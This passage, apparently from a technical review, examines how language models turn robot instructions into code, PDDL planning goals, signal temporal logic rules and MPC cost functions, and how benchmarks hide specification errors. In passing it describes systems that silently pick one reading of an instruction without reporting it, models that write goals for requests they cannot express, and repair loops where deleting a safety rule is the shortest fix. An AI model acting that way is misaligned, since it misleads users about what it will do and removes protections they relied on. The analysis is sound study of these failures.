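Liang and colleagues tested the system in simulation, with a robot arm, ten coloured blocks and ten coloured bowls. They compared it with CLIPort, a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations, and with a language model that planned in ordinary language. They allowed "seen" instructions and attributes, such as colours and directions, to appear in the prompt or the training data. Each task had 50 trials.

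| Attributes | Instructions | Type of task | CLIPort | Planner in words | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | Several steps | 78.8% | 86.4% | 97.2% |
| Seen | Seen | Spatial | 97.3% | not applicable | 89.3% |
| Unseen | Seen | Several steps | 36.8% | 88.0% | 97.6% |
| Unseen | Seen | Spatial | 0% | not applicable | 73.3% |
| Unseen | Unseen | Several steps | 0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
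| Unseen | Unseen | Spatial | 1.3% | not applicable | 62.0% |

At the time, these results were strong evidence that a language model could write working robot programs from a handful of examples. They provide much less evidence about whether the programs did what a user would have wanted.

In the detailed results, Code as Policies scored lowest on the only task with a vague distance, which asks for a block to go "a lot" to one side of a bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 50 trials (38%). The simulator needs some rule for how far "a lot" is to score the task, so a program that chose another sensible distance could fail. Coding mistakes may well explain many of the 31 failures, but the success rate doesn't separate them from mismatched distances.

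High scores can also hide choices that the instruction left open. The system put "all the blocks in different corners" in 98% of trials, but the instruction doesn't specify which block goes in which corner, so any such arrangement counts as a success. This doesn't matter with toy blocks, but the same kind of test applied to medicines and patients would not check which patient received which medicine.

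More generally, suppose an instruction permits two objectives, A and B. The user wants B, but the program pursues A without reporting the choice. The program passes if the test accepts both objectives or only A, and if it accepts only A, a program that did what the user wanted would fail. If the test accepts only B, the program fails, but its failure counts the same as a dropped block. You can't tell from the success rate in any of these cases that the instruction left a choice open.

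Newer evaluations have the same problem. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites an analysis of failed episodes from OpenRUA, a 2026 system in which a coding agent programs the robot. In about a quarter of those episodes, the test required something the instruction didn't mention or contradicted the instruction. Such benchmarks therefore record some specification errors by the test writers as robot failures.

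### Code-writing robots in 2025 and 2026

Code as Policies wrote a program and ran it. Its successors use the results to try again, often many times, and perform much better. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that ASPIRE, a system that inspects and repairs its own robot programs, went from 14% to 62% average success on one set of manipulation tasks when its designers added detailed execution records and a library of saved skills. But a system can correct only the errors that its feedback exposes, and most of the feedback concerns whether the robot carried out the task as the program defined it.

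In *CaP-X*, the model receives the program's printed output and error messages, and can also receive camera images or a written description of what has changed since the last attempt. The written descriptions improved the success rate, while raw images lowered it below what text alone achieved. A separate vision-language model writes the descriptions and judges whether the task is complete, working from the same instruction as the programmer model. If both models take "the mug" to mean the wrong mug, the vision-language model will report that the task succeeded.

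Programs in this system can send questions about ambiguous objects to Gemini 3 Pro, such as "which of these segmentation masks should I pick?" (a segmentation mask is the outline of an object in an image). This makes sense if the difficulty is seeing which outline is the apple. But if there are two apples and the user wants a particular one, Gemini has no more information about which one than the model that asked.

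Users of *CaP-X* can watch the code and the masks on a screen and type comments between attempts. In one demonstration, the robot failed to pick up an apple, the user typed "grasped the apple too high", and the second attempt succeeded. That comment corrected an execution error. A user could also type "not that apple" to correct a specification error, but comments are optional and come after the robot has acted.

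*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) let a coding agent rewrite a robot's entire controller between trials. The agent saw the reward, a log of the stages the robot went through, how close the gripper came to the object, and a few images. It reached 100% success on two simulated tasks and 91% on a third. It could identify faults as specific as a reversed sign in the conversion from camera pixels to positions. That fault makes the robot miss, so it shows up in the feedback. If the robot had stacked the wrong one of two suitable cubes and still received the full reward, the agent would have had no reason to change the controller.

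A program can be judged successful on evidence it produced itself. *Instruction-Conditioned Motion Control for Robotic Arms* (2026) trains one model to write detailed instructions for a second model, which turns them into code for a simulated arm. An audit of the training records found that the success labels came from text the generated program had printed, and that some labels disagreed with the recorded positions of the objects. Independent judges avoid this problem but also make mistakes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a comparison of thirteen vision-language judges in which the best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

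*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through code, says the benefit of running a program is being able to "verify what the model intended". Most of the feedback described above does this, but what the model intended may not be what the user intended. The survey lists human intent among the things that are not code, and treats checking a program's meaning, beyond whether it runs and passes its tests, as an open problem.

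The work that comes closest to the user's intent, *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* (2026), changes the form of the program. It deals with descriptions that leave out details such as how far away the robot should stop or where it should look. Its coding agent writes behaviour trees, which are branching programs that a robot keeps re-evaluating as its surroundings change. The upper levels of the tree correspond to what the user specified, and the lower levels hold the details the user left implicit. This division, which ordinary Python lacks, gives a reader some chance of telling the user's requirements from the model's additions.

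Given documentation and a tutorial, the agent could turn incomplete descriptions into correct programs in a robot language it had not been trained on. Another question in the study is whether users can notice mismatches and correct them step by step as the program develops. This should work well for a stopping distance, because the user can see the robot come too close and correct it. It will work less well for a detail that matters only when a child walks into the room, if no child comes in while the user is watching.

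## Planning goals and temporal rules

A program spells out the robot's steps, whereas a solver works them out from a planning goal or temporal rule. Goals and rules are shorter than programs and easier to compare with the instruction. Solvers can also prove, for example, that a plan reaches the goal or that no plan can. These proofs always catch some kinds of specification error and always miss others, and an example with two mugs shows why.

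### A mug problem in PDDL

PDDL, the usual language for planning goals, divides a task between two files. The domain file describes what stays the same from one task to the next, chiefly the robot's actions. The problem file lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal. A language model might turn "Bring me the coffee from the desk" into this problem:

```
(:objects mug1 mug2)
(:init (on-desk mug1) (on-desk mug2) (full mug2) (hand-empty))
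(:goal (with-user mug2))
```

Suppose the domain file offers four actions, where *m* stands for any mug:

| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up *m* | on-desk *m*, hand-empty | holding *m* | on-desk *m*, hand-empty |
| rush *m* | holding *m* | with-user *m*, hand-empty | holding *m*, full *m* |
| level *m* | holding *m* | steady *m* | nothing |
| walk *m* | holding *m*, steady *m* | with-user *m*, hand-empty | holding *m*, steady *m* |

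Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, set out the standard definitions. A state *s* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action *a* can run if *s* contains everything it needs, and it produces the state

γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

where del(*a*) holds the facts that the action makes false and add(*a*) those it makes true. If *g* is the set of goal facts, every state that contains *g* counts as a goal state.

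A planner that searches for the shortest plan will return two steps, pick-up and rush. They lead to the state {on-desk mug1, with-user mug2, hand-empty}, which contains the goal, so the plan is correct by the definition above. But `(full mug2)` no longer holds, because the coffee has spilled on the floor. Adding `(full mug2)` to the goal would rule out this plan, and the planner would instead pick up the mug, level it and walk.

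In a PDDL problem file, any fact not listed in the initial state is false, but a fact not listed in the goal may end up true or false, so the planner is free to change it.

Each default can cause harm without any error message. The default for goals led to the coffee on the floor. To see how the other default can cause harm, suppose an engineer has forbidden `rush` for full mugs. If the language model omits `(full mug2)` from the initial facts, the planner treats the mug as empty and the safeguard no longer applies.

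### Why a missing condition raises no alarm

Some omissions are easy to find. If the language model leaves out `(hand-empty)`, the robot can't pick anything up, so no plan exists and the planner reports failure. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a delivery example. The problem correctly lists the package, the truck, the starting point and the destination, but doesn't state that a road connects two of the places. The truck can't move, the planner's output indicates the omission, and the model adds the missing fact.

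By contrast, leaving out a goal condition can't make a solvable problem unsolvable, so the omission doesn't cause the planner to report an error. Let *g* be the goal the user would have approved, and *g′* the same goal with one condition left out. Every state that satisfies *g* also satisfies *g′*, so every plan that achieves *g* also achieves *g′*. The omission can therefore add plans but can't remove any.

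This limits what automatic repair can do. Jiang and colleagues send error messages from the planner and a syntax checker back to the language model for up to five rounds. The model has to keep the meaning of the task while it edits, but the loop stops as soon as the problem is executable, so the two-step plan that spills the coffee would end it in the first round.

### Translation tests from 2024 to 2026

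*Planetarium* was built to measure this gap. It checks whether a problem file written by a language model parses, whether a planner can solve it, and whether it is equivalent to the intended problem. For the third check, the software adds to each goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached. It then turns the model's file and the reference file into graphs and compares them. If a description doesn't specify which objects to use, as in "make a tower of height 3", the check accepts any suitable blocks.

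When given no examples, GPT-4o wrote planning problems of which 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% matched the intended problem. About 70% were therefore solvable but described the wrong problem. An evaluation that checked only whether a planner could find a plan would have scored the model at 94.4%.

Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, tested 20 models on 13,203 *Planetarium* items. The largest Llama 3.1 model did best, reaching about 32% equivalence. GPT-4o-mini ranked first at producing files that parse but was among the worst at producing equivalent ones.

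These figures are out of date, but people still cite them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck for safe agents, citing a range of 24.8% to 34.2%. Newer models do far better on the same benchmark. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave three models up to three attempts at each problem, with about 60 problems per run. Their system accepted a file if it parsed, fitted the domain, led to a valid plan and passed review by a language model. They then compared the results with reference files withheld from the system.

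| Model, without a worked example | *Planetarium*: accepted | *Planetarium*: equivalent | PDDL 2.1: accepted | PDDL 2.1: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93.2% | 98.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | 25.0% |

The translation problem that *Planetarium* posed is close to solved. But *Planetarium*'s descriptions state nearly everything the PDDL file needs, and Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that most of their test descriptions are similarly formal. A perfect score shows that a model can copy a complete description into PDDL, but a user who says "bring me the coffee" has not supplied one.

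PDDL 2.1 adds durations, quantities and a *metric*, a number for the planner to minimise or maximise, such as fuel. The low scores in the last column are partly due to a strict test, which counts a file as a mismatch if it encodes the same task differently. But some mismatches are real errors, and Rosa and colleagues list missing and incorrect metrics among them. A missing metric causes the same trouble as a missing goal condition. Without it, a plan that burns twice the fuel ranks as high as any other, and the planner can return it without reporting an error.

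Repair sometimes lowered accuracy. On one set of delivery and satellite problems, 66.7% of GPT-4.1-mini's first attempts matched the reference, compared with 56.7% of its final versions. The system had requested changes to files that were already correct.

### Requests that PDDL cannot express

"Bring me the coffee and don't drip on the laptop" can't be translated faithfully into the mug domain, which contains no laptop and no fact about dripping. The model should report this. If it instead returns `(and (with-user mug2) (full mug2))`, it has dropped half the request, but the goal will still parse, the planner will solve it, and the plan will run.

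In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested LLMs on 90 goals collected from employees of their company, which uses planning to test video games. More than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL and had not seen the domain files. A correct translation existed for 45 of the 90 goals.

Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored between 92% and 96%. Each wrote a goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible requests. Across all six, the models made this error 18 times, twice as often as they wrongly refused an expressible goal (nine times).

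An earlier prompt had led them to do this much more often. Balyo and colleagues reduced the problem by adding examples of why a goal might be inexpressible: the planning language can't represent it, the domain has no matching facts, the objects don't exist, or the request is too ambiguous. They don't report the size of the improvement.

The prompt also told the models to write simple goals with as few expressions as necessary, because they had been writing convoluted ones that were often wrong. This instruction raised accuracy and suits video games, where a tester usually wants to check one thing. In a kitchen, the same instruction could discourage a model from adding that the mug should still be full. The benchmark could not have revealed this problem, because its reference goals contain what the testers asked for.

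### Whether a language model can check the translation

A second language model might detect a missing condition that the planner can't. The limited evidence so far is not encouraging, and it comes from models that are now old or small.

Rosa and colleagues checked 24 verdicts from their critic, GPT-4.1-mini, by hand and agreed with 13. The critic accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. Where a description had several plausible readings, the critic was instructed to accept a file that matched any reasonable one, while the model that wrote the files was instructed to pick the most literal. This is sensible for a benchmark because it avoids pointless rejections, but with a robot, a critic following the same instructions would accept a file that chose between two mugs without reporting the choice.

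In *TEXT2WORLD*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied domain files, which define the actions. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write actions from plain descriptions, then asked the model and human annotators separately to find the errors. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most errors by the models they examined were missing preconditions or effects. The best of 16 models, DeepSeek-R1, scored below 60% on both preconditions and effects. The score combines the share of the right conditions that a model includes with the share of its conditions that are right.

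A plan can fail despite a carefully written goal if the domain omits an action's effect. Suppose the model that writes the mug domain leaves out that rushing empties a full mug. Even if the user asks for a full mug and the goal contains `(full mug2)`, the planner still returns pick-up and rush, because the mug stays full under the domain's rules.

### Rules with a clock

Linear temporal logic can express order and permanence, but it has no clock, so it can't express "within 30 seconds". *Signal temporal logic* (STL) can. It works on signals, meaning quantities that vary over time, such as the tilt of a mug. Its basic statements compare signals with numbers, and its main operators add time windows to the "always" and "at some time" of the earlier formulas:

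- G[*l*,*u*] φ is true at time *t* if φ is true at every moment from *t* + *l* to *t* + *u*.
- F[*l*,*u*] φ is true at time *t* if φ is true at one or more moments from *t* + *l* to *t* + *u*.

An "until" operator, U[*l*,*u*], requires one condition to hold until another becomes true within the window from *l* to *u*. A solver normally evaluates the whole formula at time 0, so *l* and *u* are in seconds from the start of the task for an outermost operator, and from the moment at which the outer operator evaluates it for a nested one.

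For the coffee, a language model might write

G[0,30](tilt < 10) ∧ F[0,30](distance < 0.5)

which keeps the mug within 10 degrees of upright for 30 seconds and brings it within half a metre of the user at some point in that time. If the user only said "quickly", all three numbers in the conditions and windows (10, 30 and 0.5) come from somewhere else.

The choice between G and F matters as much as the numbers. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, introduce the logic with a rule for an automatic gearbox. Over the next 12 seconds, whenever the car is faster than 45 metres per second, "the engine speed should remain below 2700 rpm within four seconds". Their formula is

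G[0,12](speed > 45 → F[1,4](rpm < 2700))

The F operator only requires the condition to hold at a single moment. An engine that dips to 2,699 rpm for an instant and then speeds up again satisfies the formula, even though the sentence contains the word "remain". The window also opens after one second, a delay with no basis in the sentence. Expressing "remain" would require a G inside the F, along with a duration that is missing from the sentence.

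### Asking before translating

*ClarifySTL* is a system that tries to settle such matters before any formula exists. Fang and colleagues sort the defects of a sentence into three types of vagueness and two of ambiguity:

| Defect | Complete wording | Defective wording |
|---|---|---|
| Vague time | between 0 and 10 seconds | "within the next period of time" |
| Vague number | "speed exceeds 50" | "speed is high" |
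| Vague condition | "if speed > 50 then brake activates" | "speed > 50, brake activates" |
| Ambiguous reference | x1 exceeds 0.2 and x1 stays high | x1 exceeds 0.2 and it stays high |
| Ambiguous meaning | x2 stays below 0.5 for 30 seconds after x1 exceeds 0.2 | within the next 30 seconds, x2 stays below 0.5 if x1 exceeds 0.2 |

The system deals with vagueness before ambiguity. A small language model, trained on examples of the three types, labels the vague part, and GPT-4o writes a question about it for the user. GPT-4o then rewrites the sentence to include the user's answer, and the check repeats until it finds no more vague parts.

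Questions about ambiguity take more work because no word is obviously missing. A second trained detector flags the sentence, and GPT-4o then translates it into STL several times with some randomness. It turns each formula back into English, compares the versions, and asks about the point where they differ. Judges found that 94.6% of GPT-4o's questions identified the real ambiguity when it compared the English versions, but only 67.1% did when it compared the formulas directly. Three candidate formulas per sentence were about enough.

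On Fang and colleagues' new test set, the detectors judged vagueness correctly 91.1% of the time and ambiguity 93.1%. The best general-purpose models scored 67.6% and 54.9%, and three computer science students with some training scored 79.3% and 72.0%. The models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier. The comparison favours the trained detectors because GPT-4o produced the defects by blurring or deleting parts of complete sentences, and the detectors had learned from thousands of sentences damaged in the same way. The detectors also give only a yes or no answer, without the control over error rates that conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating uncertainty, aims to provide.

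In the human evaluation, ten people with at least three years of STL experience answered the system's questions. Between 91.5% and 98.4% of the resulting formulas were correct, depending on the type of defect and the source of the sentences. When Claude Sonnet 4 asked the questions without the special training, 61.1% to 82.4% were correct.

Two other findings limit what this result means for robotics. The experts were clarifying sentences they had not written, and when two of them clarified the same sentence, their formulas matched 87.2% of the time, so about one pair in eight resolved the defect differently. The system also needed an average of 3.7 rounds per sentence on one of the test sets. That may be acceptable to an engineer writing a gearbox rule, but probably not to someone waiting for a robot to bring coffee.

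The larger limit is in the list of defects, which Fang and colleagues derived from the parts that an STL formula requires: times, numbers and logical connections. When an instruction is vague about one of these, it leaves a blank in the formula, and the system asks the user to fill it. The instruction "Bring the mug from the desk to my hand within 30 seconds, at no more than one metre per second" leaves no such blank, but it permits the robot to carry the mug upside down.

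### A clarified sentence and its formula

Fang and colleagues illustrate the whole process with one requirement. Between 10 and 150 seconds, if signal x1 exceeds 0.2, signal x2 will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks what value x2 should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin the first time x1 exceeds 0.2. The detectors find no remaining problem, and the system prints

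F[10,150](x1 > 0.2) → G[0,30](x2 < 0.5)

By the definitions above, this formula doesn't match the sentence. The G stands outside the F, so its window runs from second 0 to second 30 of the recording, regardless of when x1 crosses 0.2. The formula also uses a fixed limit of 0.5 instead of the decrease of 0.5 that the sentence describes.

Two invented recordings show the effect. In both, x1 first exceeds 0.2 at second 100.

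| Behaviour of x2 | Clarified sentence | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2.0 until second 100, then falls steadily to 1.5 by second 130 | satisfied | violated |
| Stays at 0.4 until second 100, then rises to 5.0 | violated | satisfied |

Reading the implication as inside the scope of F doesn't fix the formula, because any moment in the window when x1 is at or below 0.2 would then satisfy it.

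A faithful version is surprisingly awkward. Each basic statement in this logic looks at the signals at one moment, so it can't compare x2 with its own earlier value. Somebody has to add two signals, say *c*, which is true only at the first crossing, and *r*, which stores the value of x2 at that point. The rule then becomes

G[10,150](*c* → F[0,30](x2 ≤ *r* − 0.5))

if the sentence means that x2 should be 0.5 lower at some point within the 30 seconds. It could also mean that x2 falls by 0.5 every second. The first question has a similar flaw, since a user who is asked what value a signal should decrease may answer with the size of the drop or with the level it should reach. If the user meant the level, the limit in the formula is right and the clarified sentence is wrong. The time window is wrong in either case.

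This is only one printed example, and it may be a slip in preparing the paper rather than typical output, but the broader results are consistent with such errors. Fang and colleagues also generated test recordings for each reference formula and counted how often the system's formula gave the same result. The results matched for 82.7% of recordings on one set of sentences and 84.9% on the other, well ahead of the earlier methods but still wrong about one time in six.

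An error can get through partly because the user confirms the clarified sentence before it is translated into STL. Settling what the sentence means removes one source of error but leaves the translation unchecked.

One remedy is to show the user the formula in words. *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) describes LIMP, a system that translates instructions into linear temporal logic. LIMP uses fixed rules rather than a language model to turn the structure of the formula back into English. The user sees this translation together with the objects the system has identified, and can correct either. Fixed rules are safer here because a language model translating the gearbox formula back into English might well write "remain" again.

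LIMP succeeded on 79% of complex instructions about space and time, compared with 38% for the best of the baselines, which included Code as Policies. The first formulas were good enough without corrections from users, so the results don't show how many errors users would have caught. The English version of the formulas also leaves out some choices. How close counts as "near" is either a global setting or a guess by the language model, and the system judges "left of" from the origin of the robot's map, wherever that is.

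### What synthesis tools can report

The strongest guarantees come from *synthesis*, the method behind the structured-English system of 2008. It produces a controller that satisfies its rules whatever the surroundings do, within stated assumptions. If no such controller exists, synthesis fails, and with early tools, users had to work out why themselves. In *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Raman, Lignos and colleagues (2013) built a system that took tasks for a hospital robot in English and explained in English which ones it could not achieve. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, the later journal version, describes how the system links each part of the formula to the words it came from, so that it can tell the user in a sentence about a conflict visible only in the logic.

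Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, distinguish rules that fail in every environment from rules that some environment can defeat. "Pick up the red block" and "never pick anything up" fail everywhere. Their main example is of the other sort:

1. The robot starts at the left end of a hallway, with its camera on.
2. If it senses a person, it must not enter region 5.
3. The camera must always be on.
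4. The robot must visit the goal, at the right end.

The route to the goal goes through region 5. If the sensor always detects a person, the robot can obey the safety rules forever but never reach the goal, so no controller can guarantee all four rules.

A good explanation leaves out the camera, which has nothing to do with the conflict. Raman and Kress-Gazit therefore look for a *minimal core*, a set of requirements that can't all be met together, although the rest can be met if any one is removed. It can be found by removing requirements one at a time, repeating the synthesis, and keeping only those whose removal resolves the conflict. Here the core contains the starting position, the rule about people and the goal.

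The user then has to decide what to give up. They can assume that people always leave eventually, which lets the robot wait, but the guarantee then holds only if that assumption is true. They can also delete the rule about people. When a language model makes the repair and success means that synthesis works, deleting the rule is the shortest edit.

If the user never mentions people, the tool doesn't report the conflict that the rule about people would have caused. Instead, it returns a controller, proved to satisfy the remaining rules, that sends the robot through region 5 even when someone is standing there. Omitting a rule can't cause synthesis to fail, because any controller that obeys the full set of rules also obeys every smaller set. A missing goal condition can't make a planning problem unsolvable for the same reason. The rule that stops the robot has to come from somewhere other than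 the instruction, such as a list of safety rules enforced at run time.

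## Cost functions for model predictive control

A cost function only ranks motions from better to worse, whereas a planning goal is either reached or not. An optimiser can therefore nearly always return the lowest-cost motion it found, however bad that motion is. Contradictory temporal rules make synthesis fail, but two contradictory cost terms produce a compromise without any warning of the conflict.

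*When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, describes the usual cost in MPC as a task objective, such as distance to a goal, plus terms that penalise aggressive or complex motion. Users mostly talk about the task objective. The penalty terms, and their weight relative to the objective, usually come from a source other than the user.

### How Language to Rewards works

People tend to describe outcomes, such as a robot standing up, and not the forces in its motors. Yu and colleagues therefore had a language model set targets for outcomes and left the forces to an optimiser. Their reward for a state *s* and an action *a* is

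R(*s*, *a*) = −Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · *n*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*, *ψ*ᵢ))

Each residual *r*ᵢ measures how far the robot is from one target, *ψ*ᵢ, and equals zero when the robot reaches it. For example, if the body should be 0.3 metres high, the residual is the current height minus 0.3. The norm *n*ᵢ turns the residual into a penalty, and the weight *w*ᵢ sets how much that penalty counts. Because the reward has a minus sign in front of the weighted penalties, maximising it is the same as minimising a cost.

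An instruction goes through three stages:

1. GPT-4, in the role of *Motion Descriptor*, fills in a template that describes the motion in English, with blanks for things like body height and direction.
2. GPT-4, in the role of *Reward Coder*, turns the description into function calls that set the targets.
3. An optimiser called MuJoCo MPC uses a physics simulator to find the actions with the highest total reward.

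| Symbol | Meaning | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, *a* | State and action | The simulator computes the state, and the optimiser chooses the action |
| *r*ᵢ | What to measure | Engineers write the list, and the model chooses from it |
| *ψ*ᵢ | The target | The user, if the instruction contains a number; otherwise the model or the template's default |
| *n*ᵢ | Shape of the penalty | Engineers |
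| *w*ᵢ | Importance of the penalty | Engineers, though the model can set it to zero |

The last row follows the paper's appendix, which says that the engineers chose the weights and the language model could only switch a term off. The main text says the model adjusted all the weights, but the published prompts agree with the appendix, since none of their functions accepts a weight. For the four-legged robot, the weight is 1.0 for body height, 0.1 for sideways roll and 2 for the height of a foot. Yu and colleagues picked values that gave the terms about the same magnitude. This makes the optimisation behave well, but it is unrelated to how much a user minds a tilted robot.

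### Prompts with no way to say "not specified"

When the user gives no target, the value comes from the prompt's defaults or the model's judgement. In the template for the four-legged robot, body height defaults to 0.3 metres and every other number to 0.0. The template requires lines about the body but not about individual feet. The model must fill in every blank and is told to "just use your best judgement" if unsure. The prompt also lets it assume that the robot can do anything, "even for the most challenging task", and so gives it no grounds for objecting to a request.

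The Reward Coder's functions accept `None` to switch some terms off, but the rules for using it conflict. One rule is "Do not use None for anything", another permits `None` for four of the body's settings, and the function's description requires it for one setting in each of two pairs. The body's height, pitch and roll always need a number.

Suppose a user tells the robot to cross the room and doesn't mention its tilt. The user may want the body level, may not care, or may have a preference they didn't think to state. In all three cases the Reward Coder has to write a number, probably zero, and the optimiser then tries to keep the body level. `None`, where the rules allow it, would suit the user who doesn't care. The interface has no value for a preference the user didn't think to state, which is the only case where the system should ask the user.

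In one of the published conversations, a user undoes such a choice. After asking the robot to stand on its back feet, the user tells it that the front paws don't need to be at a certain height and to "just leave it to the controller". Later the user asks for a moonwalk and has to explain that this means walking backwards while the feet swing as if going forwards. The user could make both corrections because they could watch the simulated robot and nothing was at stake.

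The prompts also contain plain mistakes. In the Reward Coder's prompt, the hind legs are named "back" in the function that positions a foot and "rear" in the function that makes a foot step, but the worked example uses "back" for both. In the prompt for the robot hand, the description of the function that sets an object's height refers to its orientation. In the prompt that Yu and colleagues wrote for their comparison system, Code as Policies, one function has a default duration of 10 seconds, but its description gives the default as 2. If a model relied on the description and left the duration out, the motion would last five times as long as intended, with no error message.

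### What the 17 tasks measured

In 2023, Yu and colleagues tested the system in simulation on nine tasks for the four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a human-like hand. For each task they generated ten reward programs and ran each one 50 times. The system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for Code as Policies. This was good evidence that a language model could set up an optimisation problem for movements that no programmer had written in advance.

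Yu and colleagues also chose what counted as success. A robot told to lift an object to 0.5 metres passed if the object stayed above 0.4 metres for a second. A robot told to move one object to another passed if the two ended up less than 10 centimetres apart, so an apple beside a bowl could count the same as an apple in it. These thresholds are reasonable for a test of motion, but a user who needed the objects closer together would have counted some of the successes as failures.

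The template mattered a great deal. Without it, the Reward Coder often failed at "Open the drawer" because it rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle. The template's first line for this robot describes where the palm should go, so the model was very unlikely to omit this step.

The likely problem is that the optimiser plans only a short way ahead, and when the hand is far from the handle, moving it closer doesn't lower the cost. This isn't strictly a specification error, because the user did want the drawer open. Some cost terms therefore describe what the user wants and others guide the search, but the optimiser adds them all up in the same way.

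When engineers moved to a real arm, they added another cost term because the optimiser had produced fast, dexterous movements that real hardware couldn't perform. The new term penalised hand speeds above 0.3 and joint speeds above 0.7 (presumably metres and radians per second), discouraged moving objects fast, and favoured keeping the gripper open until it was near something. This is a sensible way to protect a robot, but it works against any user who says "quickly", and the user has no way of knowing that the term is there.

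### The weight that decides whether the coffee spills

A small calculation shows how much can depend on one weight. Suppose the robot carries a mug of coffee one metre in a straight line, speeding up for the first half and braking equally hard for the second. If the trip takes *T* seconds, the acceleration is *a* = 4/*T*² metres per second squared. "Quickly" becomes a cost on time, and a smoothness term penalises acceleration, so the optimiser minimises

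*T* + *w*·*a*² = *T* + 16*w*/*T*⁴

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 = 64*w*/*T*⁵, and therefore *T* = (64*w*)^(1/5).

The surface of the coffee tilts while the mug accelerates. If we treat the tilt as steady, its slope is *a*/9.81, where *a* is the mug's horizontal acceleration in m/s². In a mug with a radius of 4 cm, the coffee therefore rises by 4*a*/9.81 cm at one side. With 1 cm of free rim, it spills when *a* exceeds about 2.45 m/s².

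| Weight *w* | Time *T* | Acceleration *a* | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.45 s | 1.9 m/s² | stays in |
| 0.053 | 1.28 s | 2.45 m/s² | reaches the rim |
| 0.01 | 0.91 s | 4.8 m/s² | spills |

Both 0.1 and 0.01 look like ordinary values for the weight *w*, and the instruction gives no reason to choose one over the other. Asking the user wouldn't help much, because *w* is in seconds to the fifth power per square metre, and nobody has a preference about a quantity in those units. A weight that works for one trip can fail on another. Over four metres, for example, *w* = 0.1 produces an acceleration of 2.5 m/s², which spills the coffee.

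A hard constraint, *a* ≤ 2.45, keeps the coffee in the mug whatever the weight is. With *w* = 0.01 or less, the trip takes 1.28 seconds, the shortest time the constraint permits. Weights above 0.053 make the trip slower.

Somebody still has to choose the 2.45 limit, and the right value depends on the mug and how full it is. Real coffee also sloshes, so a safe limit would be lower. A person can test a limit by filling a mug and checking whether the coffee stays in, but there is no similar test for whether 0.1 is the right weight for smoothness.

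### Constraints written by a language model

The reward in Language to Rewards cannot include hard constraints. *NARRATE* (Ismail, Arbues and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to write both costs and hard constraints. One call to the model splits the task into steps. For each step, a second call writes a cost to minimise and the equality and inequality constraints that the motion must satisfy. Engineers add two more constraints to every task, which keep the gripper above the table and limit its speed.

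To see how much the constraints contributed, Ismail and colleagues also ran the system with costs alone, 50 times per task in simulation:

| Task | Success, costs only | Success, with constraints | Collision failures, costs only | Collision failures, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 50% | 92% | 48% | 2% |
| Arrange cubes in an L | 24% | 58% | 66% | 12% |
| Build a pyramid | 32% | 76% | 58% | 2% |
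| Clean a pan | 64% | 62% | 10% | 4% |
| Move a wet sponge | 64% | 68% | 18% | 16% |
| Cook a steak | 0% | 30% | 50% | 30% |

Constraints helped most in tasks with objects that could be knocked over. The steak task better illustrates constraints missing from the instruction, which was only "cook the steak". Two robot arms had to carry a frying pan by its two handles, and the pan would fall unless the grippers stayed a constant distance apart. The user hadn't mentioned this requirement, but the model wrote it as an equation. Without constraints, the robots never succeeded.

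A hard constraint can still be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the robot has to move over a blue cube while avoiding a red one and a green one. The resulting inequality keeps the gripper's position at least half a side length from the centre of each cube to avoid. A sphere of that radius just fits inside the cube, so the inequality lets the middle of the gripper touch a face and leaves no room for the fingers or anything they are holding. Few stacking runs ended in a collision, so this evidently did little harm, but the constraint could have been satisfied even when the gripper hit a cube. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that nothing verifies the constraints the model predicts.

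The rule for moving on to the next step has a similar weakness. The system moves on when the cost is low enough, when the cost stops changing, or when time runs out. A robot that gets stuck halfway through a step therefore starts the next one as if it had finished.

Newer models translate constraints well when the requirement is complete. In *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models*, Brosius, Takubo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 three written requirements for a spacecraft manoeuvre, such as staying within 30 metres of another spacecraft for 15,000 seconds. When the model also received a mathematical description of the basic problem, 95% to 98% of its programs ran and produced the required trajectory. When it received only the basic code and the requirement, at most 5% did. As in *Planetarium*, the descriptions left almost nothing out.

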